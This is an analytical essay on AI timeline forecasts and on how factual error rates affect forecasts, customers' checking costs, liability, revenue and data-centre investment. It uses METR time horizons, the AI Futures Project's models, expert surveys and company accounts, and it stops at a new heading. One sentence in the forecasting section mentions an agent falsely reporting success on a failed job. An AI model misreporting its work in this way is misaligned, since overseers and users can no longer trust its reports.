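The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reader objected that no company will ever face that choice, so people could disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. The AI Futures Project accepted the criticism but had not found a better definition.

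The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's 80% horizons. The forecaster guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need and extends the trend until it reaches that length. The full model then adjusts the trend, because growth in computing power may slow, AI may speed up AI research, and each doubling of the horizon may come more easily than the last. The required horizon is mostly a judgment call. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

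In April 2026 he cut his requirement from three years of human work to one (about 2,000 hours) because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He and his colleague Eli Lifland also switched to METR's newer data and raised their estimates of how fast horizons were growing.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon required, April 2026 | 1 year | 125 years |
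| Current doubling time, April 2026 | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| Median date for an Automated Coder, before the update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Median date for an Automated Coder, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Lowering the requirement from three years to one saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. The change therefore accounts for at most about a third of the year-and-a-half shift in Kokotajlo's median.

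The gap between one year and 125 years comes partly from a disagreement about reliability. In a reply to a reader, Lifland wrote that Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder doesn't need as high a success rate, and that its tasks are shorter. A longer horizon at 80% can stand in for a higher success rate on shorter tasks. If an agent's chance of failure per hour is constant, an 80% horizon of one year corresponds to a 99% horizon of about 90 hours, and an 80% horizon of 125 years to a 99% horizon of more than five years.

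Lifland calculated that this large difference delays the Automated Coder by only 14 months. Putting his requirement into Kokotajlo's version of the model moves the date from October 2028 to December 2029. The seven extra doublings would take 31 months at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, but they take less time in the model because it assumes that doublings get easier.

### What a stricter threshold costs

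The effect of reliability is easier to see without the rest of the model. If a stricter requirement calls for a horizon $R$ times as long, and horizons double every $D$ months, then

$$\text{delay} = D \cdot \log_2 R$$

The table applies this to several changes in the requirement. It is arithmetic, not a forecast.

| Change in the requirement | $R$ | Doublings | Delay if $D$ = 4 months | Delay if $D$ = 8 months |
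|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% success, narrower recent gap | 5 | 2.3 | 9 months | 19 months |
| 50% to 80% success, wider recent gap | 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 27 months |
| 80% to 98% success, constant hazard | 11 | 3.5 | 14 months | 28 months |
| 80% to 99% success, constant hazard | 22 | 4.5 | 18 months | 36 months |
| 80% to 99% success, declining hazard ($k$ = 0.6) | 175 | 7.5 | 30 months | 60 months |

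The fivefold and tenfold gaps are roughly those METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, though Mythos's gap could be wider because its 50% horizon is only a lower bound. The calculation assumes that horizons at every success rate double at the same speed, so the gaps between them stay constant. If better error correction narrowed a tenfold gap to a fivefold one over a year, the 80% horizon would double four times while the 50% horizon doubled three times.

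The same arithmetic gives a date for Kokotajlo's requirement. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in spring 2026. Getting from there to a 2,000-hour work-year takes

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{3.1} \approx 9.3 \text{ doublings}$$

or about 37 months at four months each and 75 months at eight. Doubling the doubling time adds over three years, while insisting on 99% success instead of 80% adds a year and a half at the current pace. So a forecaster who is unsure about both has more to gain from studying the growth rate.

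It also matters a great deal whether the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes $g$ times as long as the one before, $n$ doublings take $D(1-g^n)/(1-g)$ months. With $D$ at four months:

| Length of each doubling | Months to a 1-year horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% shorter than the last ($g$ = 0.95) | 30 | 45 |
| Constant ($g$ = 1) | 37 | 65 |
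| 5% longer than the last ($g$ = 1.05) | 46 | 97 |

When doublings get shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after a finite time, which is 80 months in the first row. An infinite horizon is arguably reasonable, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have no limit on its horizon measured against people. Agents could reach that point by catching nearly all their own mistakes, so assuming ever-faster doublings partly means assuming that agents will get better at correcting errors.

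There is little data on which to base that bet. A January note from METR (2026), written by one of the main researchers on its time-horizon study, observes that the AI Futures Project's setting for this one effect can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the same complaint and offers a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. (The 99% in its title is the share of AI research and development that AI would do, not a success rate.)

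### How much of the delay could factual errors explain?

Factual errors cause only some of an agent's failures. If they make up a constant share of the agent's fatal errors, removing them lengthens every time horizon (the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate) by the same factor. Forecasters can convert that factor into months using the rate at which horizons are growing.

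| Share of fatal errors that are factual | Horizon without them | Time gained if $D$ = 4 months | Time gained if $D$ = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as long | 1.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | 2 times as long | 4 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 10 times as long | 13 months | 27 months |

So unless factual errors cause most failures on long tasks, eliminating hallucination would bring an Automated Coder forward by only a few months. Nobody has measured what share of these failures factual errors cause, but tests catch many false beliefs in programming, which suggests that the share isn't among the highest in the table.

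This estimate does not hold if some failures don't depend on task length. Suppose an agent's work contains a fatal false statement in 2% of jobs, long or short. Its success rate can then never exceed 98%, so it has no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon becomes. An employer who needs 99% reliability would have to wait until someone fixes these errors, because further doublings of the 50% horizon would not help.

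Current tests couldn't detect such a floor. METR estimated in a January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, while the original study had only about 170 tasks in total. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero, which would look just like a hallucination problem. Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it seems, because METR fits a single two-parameter curve to all the results. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at anything.

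The same note says that work where failures have serious consequences and checking is difficult needs a success rate of at least 98% before automating it is worthwhile. Some forecasters expect AI to succeed half the time on far longer tasks than it can do reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of more like hours or days. If the chance of failure were the same in each hour of a task, the 90% horizon would be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of two work-years would have a 90% horizon of about 600 hours. Redwood's much wider gap implies that most of the remaining difficulty lies in a minority of tasks that go wrong early, even among tasks that are easy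 to check.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had become less comfortable basing its forecast on horizons. It said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. All three forecasters gave uplift the most weight.

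A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. With a current uplift of $U_0$, a required uplift of $U_1$ and a doubling time of $d$, the wait is

$$d \cdot \log_2\frac{U_1-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date around May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

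An advantage of uplift is that it already accounts for errors, so nobody has to pick a success rate. When an engineer loses an afternoon to a function that the AI invented, they get less done, and the measured uplift is lower.

The trouble is that nobody knows the number. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, because a METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself considered too low since people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date from 2028 to spring 2030. The doubling time rests largely on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. (Kokotajlo allowed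 for some of this by choosing a longer doubling time than the surveys imply.)

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. I find this only mildly reassuring, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced those choices. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own estimates.

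Overall, the August forecasts predicted slightly earlier dates than the April ones. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030, below the 70% he got from the model, and at 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out delays from regulation or voluntary pauses. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by 24 November 2026.

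### Does anyone give hallucination as a reason?

Halstead comes closest to addressing this in the August update, where he writes that "epistemics and alignment" could be the bottleneck for an Automated Coder. Roughly, he means whether a system keeps track of what it knows and tries to do what people want, as distinct from narrow technical skill. These problems have already reduced uplift, so the uplift trend to date should reflect them. But if coding needs both technical skill and sound judgment about what is true, and judgment improves more slowly, it will increasingly limit progress and the trend will slow. For example, better technical skill alone won't fix an agent that falsely reports success on a failed job.

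None of the three names hallucination as a reason for his August forecast. Lifland lengthens his timeline to account for unknown flaws in the model and for data shortages, particularly where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. The concern about data overlaps with factual error, because synthetic data can contain the mistakes of the language model that wrote it. In December, Kokotajlo named two limits of current AI that he found especially plausible: models learn little from experience after training, and they need far more data than people do. He doubted that either had to be overcome before AI could greatly speed up AI research.

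### The expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). For its spring 2026 survey, it defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

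The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

News reports tend to drop the "if". An 80% chance of arrival and an even chance of 2050 or earlier, given arrival, make 40% by 2050. The unconditional median would be somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

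In late July 2026, the median dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The latter must have general robotic abilities, which the expert panel's definition leaves out, but it doesn't have to carry out long projects or make scientific discoveries. A system could meet this definition while making too many mistakes to hold most office jobs.

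Different definitions clearly explain some of the gap between 2032 and 2050. The panel's definition covers every desk-based occupation, so one profession where errors remain too common could delay the date for all of them. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, instead used a framework that averages scores across many abilities, so a system could do badly on a small part of the test and still pass. They judged that the best models were already halfway to AGI. Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

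The wording of a question can also shift forecasts more than it should. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is far larger than the difference in meaning can justify.

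But definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress, since their forecasts for METR's horizon differ even though they define it in nearly the same way. The median expert on the panel expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the general public by 2037. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder is mid-2028, and he thinks that requires an 80% horizon of about 2,000 hours.

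The panel's forecasts also imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only another 1.2 doublings, but the 2030 date allows more than three years for them. Either the experts expected this slowdown, or they answered each question without comparing it with the others.

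While the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which was already close to the forecasts for the end of the year. Eight hours is less than 1.4 doublings away, or about 11 months even at eight months per doubling. This is a reason to give the panel's near-term dates less weight. It is weaker evidence about 2050, because benchmark results can improve quickly while reliability in the least reliable occupation on the list improves slowly.

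The institute asked the panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the results doesn't include the answers. The summary is therefore no evidence that the experts gave later dates because they worry about hallucination.

### How forecasts about hallucination turned out

Some AI executives have made forecasts about hallucination itself, and their deadlines have passed. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, wrote on Twitter that "LLM hallucinations will be largely eliminated by 2025." (LLM stands for large language model.)

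He was wrong, whether "by 2025" meant the start or the end of the year. By OpenAI's count, 4.5% of the claims GPT-5's thinking version made with browsing on were false in August 2025, which was a large improvement but far from elimination. In November 2025, all but three models got at least as many questions wrong as right without search on AA-Omniscience, a deliberately hard test.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more careful. In June 2023 he told an audience in India that he expected to get hallucination to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years," and that by then "we won't still talk about these."

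His forecast window ran from December 2024 to June 2025. "Much better" is too vague to grade strictly, but OpenAI's newest major model at the end of it was o3, which was hardly better than GPT-4o with browsing on and worse than o1 on questions about people. GPT-5 brought the big improvement two months after the deadline, so the first part of the forecast looks more late than wrong. The last part was wrong, since news outlets reported on o3's hallucinations that spring and OpenAI published a paper on the subject in September.

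Reid Hoffman's 2023 forecast of three months was further off than either. All three men had a commercial interest in optimism, and three forecasts are a small sample. Still, the expert panel seems to have erred in the opposite direction. The executives expected factual errors to disappear faster than they did, while time horizons had by May nearly reached the level the panel forecast for the end of 2026. Lowering a forecast of general capability because Suleyman had been too optimistic about hallucination would probably have made it less accurate.

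### A slowdown and a change in approach, in months

The two explanations for a stalled error rate change a forecast in different ways. The table shows how long it would take from spring 2026 to reach a one-year horizon, at 80% success for work that someone can check and at 99% for work that nobody checks. Like the tables above, it is only a calculation that assumes a constant hazard.

| Case | Checked work, 80% success | Unchecked work, 99% success |
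|---|---|---|
| Horizons keep doubling every 4 months | 37 months | 55 months |
| Doubling time rises to 8 months after a year | 63 months | 98 months |
| Doubling time rises to 8 months at once | 75 months | 110 months |
| Horizons double every 4 months, but 2% of unchecked jobs fail on facts | 37 months | Never, until that share falls below 1% |

A general slowdown in AI progress delays all uses of AI, and the most demanding ones by the most months, because they have the most doublings left. A forecaster who became convinced that one is happening should push back the dates for both an Automated Coder and AGI.

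If developers have merely shifted their effort to reasoning, programming and tools, the Automated Coder can arrive on schedule while uses that depend on unchecked facts are delayed. The same evidence should then hardly change Kokotajlo's forecast, but it could push the panel's AGI date back by years, because the panel's definition of AGI includes law, medicine and every other desk job. However, automated coding would speed up research on everything, including factual reliability. How much this would help is uncertain, because researchers would still need a way to tell true answers from false ones in fields where checking is slow.

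A change in approach also makes it harder to choose which trend to extend. METR's time horizons doubled every six or seven months over the long run, but about every four months more recently. At the long-run pace, 9.3 doublings would take 56 to 65 months, compared with about 37 at the recent pace. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning had caused the speed-up. Companies can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards the older trend. By April new models had stayed on the faster trend, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time. His original reasoning may still prove right, because four months of data can't rule out a later slowdown.

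Coding trends may also be a poor guide to progress on other tasks when developers concentrate on coding. METR's January note reports that time horizons for visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. At four months per doubling, closing that gap would take 21 to 27 months, which is longer than it would take to go from 80% to 99% success under a constant hazard.

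## How do error rates change forecasts of revenue and investment?

Someone forecasting revenue, unlike someone forecasting timelines, has to account for what mistakes cost customers, because customers weigh that cost against what the model's answers save them. Two companies can therefore buy the same model, see the same error rate and make opposite decisions about using it.

### When is an answer worth checking?

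Suppose a model answers a question that would otherwise take $60 of an employee's time. An undetected error costs the company $500, including the cost of redoing the work. For $15 a reviewer can check the answer, and reviewers catch and fix 90% of errors. The average value of an answer, in dollars, is then

$$\text{Unchecked} = 60 - 500e \qquad \text{Checked} = 45 - 50e$$

where $e$ is the error rate. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the price of the model.)

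| Error rate | Value unchecked, in dollars | Value checked, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | -40 | 35 |
| 10% | 10 | 40 |
| 5% | 35 | 42.50 |
| 3.3% | 43.33 | 43.33 |
| 1% | 55 | 44.50 |

Using a language model without checking its answers loses money when more than 12% of them are wrong. With checking, it remains worthwhile up to an error rate of 90%. The two approaches are equally profitable at an error rate of 15/450, or 3.3%. Below that rate, checking costs more than the errors it catches would, so the company should stop checking.

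For a company that checks every answer, reducing the error rate from 10% to 5% adds only $2.50 per answer. Reducing it further to 1% adds another $12.50, mostly because the company no longer needs the reviewer.

The threshold is different for other kinds of work. In the next table, each answer still saves $60 and a check still catches 90% of errors, but the costs of a mistake and a check vary. The error rate falls from 5% to 3%.

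| Use | Cost of an undetected error, in dollars | Cost of a check, in dollars | Effect of the fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for a meeting | 20 | 15 | None, the customer uses the model unchecked at both rates |
| The example above | 500 | 15 | The customer keeps using the model but stops checking |
| Research that costs more to check than to do | 1,500 | 70 | The customer starts using the model |
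| Work where a mistake is disastrous | 100,000 | 70 | None, the customer avoids the model at both rates |

The same small improvement brings in a new customer for the research but changes nothing for the meeting. Forecasting revenue from a lower error rate therefore requires knowing how many tasks are close to a threshold, which is much harder to find out than the error rate itself.

Abstention also matters for revenue. In the original example, a right answer is worth $60, an unnoticed wrong one loses $440, and an abstention is worth nothing. At those values, GPT-5.5's results on AA-Omniscience (57% right, 37% wrong) would lose a user who doesn't check answers about $129 per question, while Gemini 4 Carbon's (59% right, 5% wrong) would gain them about $13. The exact amounts mean little, since most office work is easier than these questions, but customers who can't check answers would have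 good reason to buy only Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Revenue grew while errors persisted

Anthropic had to disclose its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the annual figures, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* adds those for the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so most of its figures come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

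| Company | Period | Revenue, in billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | 0.39 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4.59 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | 33.2 | Amended prospectus |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | About 81, annualised | Amended prospectus |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 6, annualised | News report |
| OpenAI | Start of 2026 | 20, annualised | News report |
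| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | 10 | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | Close to 50, annualised | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | 50, annualised | Unnamed sources |

An annualised revenue figure is often one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it is much higher than what a fast-growing company has actually earned. It can also be very wrong. In September several news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion, but the company then told investors it was almost $50 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The difference came mainly from an attempt to make the figure comparable with Anthropic's.

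Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners such as Amazon in its revenue. It pays the partners about 16% of those sales, which made up half of its revenue in 2025. If they still make up half, subtracting the payments would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.6 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

Anthropic reports that its third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier, although its best models still got about a fifth of AA-Omniscience questions wrong. This growth refutes the strongest commercial version of the bottleneck claim, that factual errors keep AI companies from finding a large market. But revenue figures exclude lost sales, so they don't show how much customers would have spent on a more reliable model. Customers may have bought Claude largely for programming, where tests make errors easy to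 catch, and avoided it for research that takes more work to check than to do.

OpenAI's accounts can't be used to separate the effect of fewer factual errors on revenue from other causes. In mid-August, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, annualised revenue was just over $40 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). By the end of September it was close to $50 billion. Astra made fewer factual errors than earlier OpenAI models, but it was also better at mathematics and unfamiliar games, and OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes.

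OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. In *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, people familiar with the matter largely blamed the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. One of them said that November's figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Anthropic's quarterly growth had also slowed, from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions a data-retention problem with Claude Fable, unpopular Opus models, competition from Astra and perhaps the summer season. Neither account singles out factual errors. Sales evidently depend on many qualities of a model, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that hallucination is the reason when they stall.

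### Does checking use up the gains?

Companies that use AI widely often earn little from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents across their business, up from 27% a year earlier. Eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But only 37% reported any effect on company earnings, the same share as the year before, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (2026).

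The 40% applies only to large firms, which employed just 36% of the 1,719 respondents, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026). The 37% includes every company where AI added to earnings, whether by 0.1% or 10%, so it could stay flat even if gains grew at companies that already had some.

The survey doesn't show how much of the gap comes from factual errors, and other explanations are at least as plausible. An employee who saves an hour a day adds nothing to earnings unless the company sells more work or spends less on wages. People also tend to overestimate how much faster AI makes them. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that the cost of running AI limits its use at several companies.

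Two details count slightly against errors as the main cause. First, error rates on several tests fell a lot between the two surveys, but the share of companies with any effect on earnings didn't change. However, in the value model, errors can fall without changing demand if most tasks are still far from a threshold. Second, knowledge management was the second most common business function for scaling agents, at 11% of respondents compared with 12% for IT, even though one would expect false statements to do harm when finding and summarising a company's own documents.

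Studies of programming come closer to measuring how much work checking takes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers did not become faster, and the company kept up mainly by letting more changes skip human review.

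AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to get from the first human review to acceptance, drew about 9% more human comments and were about 56% longer. The company accepted them just as often, after allowing for author, month and size. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly across the company. This suggests that less human review didn't cause a large increase in bad code, though a team reverses a change only when someone notices a problem, so subtle mistakes could have got through.

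*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a larger study by Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations. People went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The study by He and colleagues found more comments but no more rounds. The two studies disagree about the form the extra work takes, but in both it is fairly modest for each change.

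The volume of code probably adds more to the reviewing burden than its errors do. If the number of changes doubles and each takes 20% more effort to review, total reviewing work rises to 2.4 times its old level. Over two-thirds of that increase would have happened even if the new code were no harder to review.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that too much reviewing can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. In the value model, if tired reviewers catch 70% of errors instead of 90%, a checked answer is worth $37.50 instead of $42.50 at a 5% error rate. Checking is then worth its cost only when the error rate is above 4.3%, up from 3.3%, so a company has less reason to pay for reviews as their quality falls.

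*Level Up!* describes two camps of developers, one that considers human review the bottleneck and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has taken the more radical position and instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a bigger gap between activity and output, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't increase to match. With a 180% increase in activity, releases per unit of activity fell by more than half.

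Faulty AI code is probably not the main reason for the gap. If it were, teams should be rejecting much of it, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, they accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes. One company may not represent the whole industry, but other explanations fit better. Each release may contain more code, testing and coordination may take as long as before, and someone still has to decide what is worth building. The lack of extra downloads also suggests that some of the new software met no demand, which more accurate code wouldn't have changed. Errors such as invented packages do add to testing and review time, but none of these studies measures that time separately, so the errors' share of the gap is unknown, though probably small.

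### Who pays for an undetected mistake?

The cost of a mistake depends partly on courts, contracts and insurers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by those decisions when questioned. The judge found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

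If an undetected invented citation cost a lawyer only $5,000, a $15 check that catches 90% of them would pay for itself at any error rate above 0.33%. An undetected one also damages the lawyer's reputation and may lose the case. Looking up a citation costs little and nearly always shows whether the case exists, so lawyers can profit from a model that invents some citations, as long as they look them up. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder.

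Errors can also cost companies money on work they sell. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 with the Australian government, after an academic found invented references in its report. The revised version disclosed the use of a tool built on an OpenAI model. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed, so Deloitte lost money over errors that did not affect its advice.

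In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In all three cases, the business that used the AI tool, not the tool's developer, paid for the error.

Insurance could spread such losses, but some insurers want to avoid them. Verisk writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, and it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harm from advertising, so a bad legal memo would normally fall under professional liability instead. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that extends to professional liability.

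An insurance exclusion can change demand even if the model stays the same. Suppose an insurer covers 80% of the $500 loss in the example, so an undetected error costs the company only $100. Leaving premiums aside, checking then saves money only when more than 16.7% of answers are wrong. If the insurer withdraws the cover, that threshold falls back to 3.3%. At an error rate of 10%, the company would therefore pay for checking only if it were uninsured. This helps explain why insurers are wary, since cover gives customers less reason to look for mistakes.

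Developers may not always avoid paying for their models' errors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If courts made developers pay more of the cost of errors, customers would check the models' output less and developers would have to raise prices to recover their losses.

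### What investors have at stake

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips. In the third quarter, they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. After the companies reported those results, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the year's total at $720 billion to $740 billion.

Some of these companies can no longer pay for their capital spending out of current income. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. In 2026 they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. The four companies' combined market value fell by about $900 billion in one day. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the fall to heavy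 spending and, at Google, to slower growth in search revenue. Demand for computing power was still strong, with revenue up 103% at Google's cloud business and 39% at Amazon's.

To give investors a return of 10% a year, $730 billion of equipment that lasts five years must bring in roughly $193 billion a year after running costs. AI doesn't have to cover the whole amount, because some of the equipment serves advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud customers. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $131 billion, before costs.

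If a general slowdown reduced the equipment's income by a fifth, that income would be worth about $584 billion, or $146 billion less than the equipment cost. But slower progress might also give companies less reason to replace old chips. If the equipment then lasted seven years, the reduced income would be worth about $750 billion, so the longer life would offset the fall in demand and investors would lose nothing.

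AI developers are more exposed because they have promised to pay for computing power years ahead. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That $70.7 billion is 87% of its annualised revenue at the end of October. Its customers mostly pay by use and can cut back at any time. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. But Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the company sold shares.

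OpenAI has less room for disappointing results. It has about $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade, and its third-quarter operating loss was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relies on reports about a presentation to investors. The company says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the quarter.

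### A slowdown compared with costlier answers

A slowdown and a change in technical approach would affect these companies differently. Suppose a developer expects revenue of $160 billion and has committed to spend $120 billion on computing power. In a slowdown, it would earn only $110 billion. If the technical approach changed instead, it would earn the expected revenue, but each answer would need 25% more computing power for searching and checking.

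| Case | Revenue, in billions of dollars | Computing cost, in billions of dollars | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| Slowdown | 110 | 120 | -10 |
| Costlier answers | 160 | 150 | 10 |

Both cases hurt the developer. If answers cost more to produce, the owner of the data centres receives another $30 billion. In a slowdown, the owner receives nothing extra and may have a customer that can't pay. Which explanation is right therefore matters a great deal to shareholders in data-centre companies, even if closed-book error rates look the same in both cases.

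Anthropic's results show how sensitive profits are to the cost of computing. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although revenue grew by almost half. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the swing to $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts. A permanent rise in the computing power each answer needs would reduce the profit margin in the same way, though the third-quarter cost may have had nothing to do with checking answers.

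The developer might be able to pass the cost on to customers. In the value model, an answer is worth at most $42.50 at a 5% error rate, when a person checks it. If the model searched more, compared several attempts and got errors down to 2%, an unchecked answer would be worth $50. The customer would gain if the extra computing cost less than $7.50 per answer, and would then spend money on computing power that used to go to reviewers. The rise of automated review that He and colleagues observed is a step in that direction, although the AI reviewer there also has to be good enough to replace the person.

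Persistent errors could raise spending on data centres if extra computing removes them. If customers can neither check answers at low cost nor buy a model that is reliable enough, they won't spend more on checking or models. Large parts of law and medicine would then stay out of the market, and any revenue forecast that counted on them would be too high.

Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the big data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an article on the regional Italian news site LaC News24. The companies would have to commit much of that money before anyone could know whether error rates had fallen to the thresholds at which customers start buying.

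### Bulls, bears and their interests

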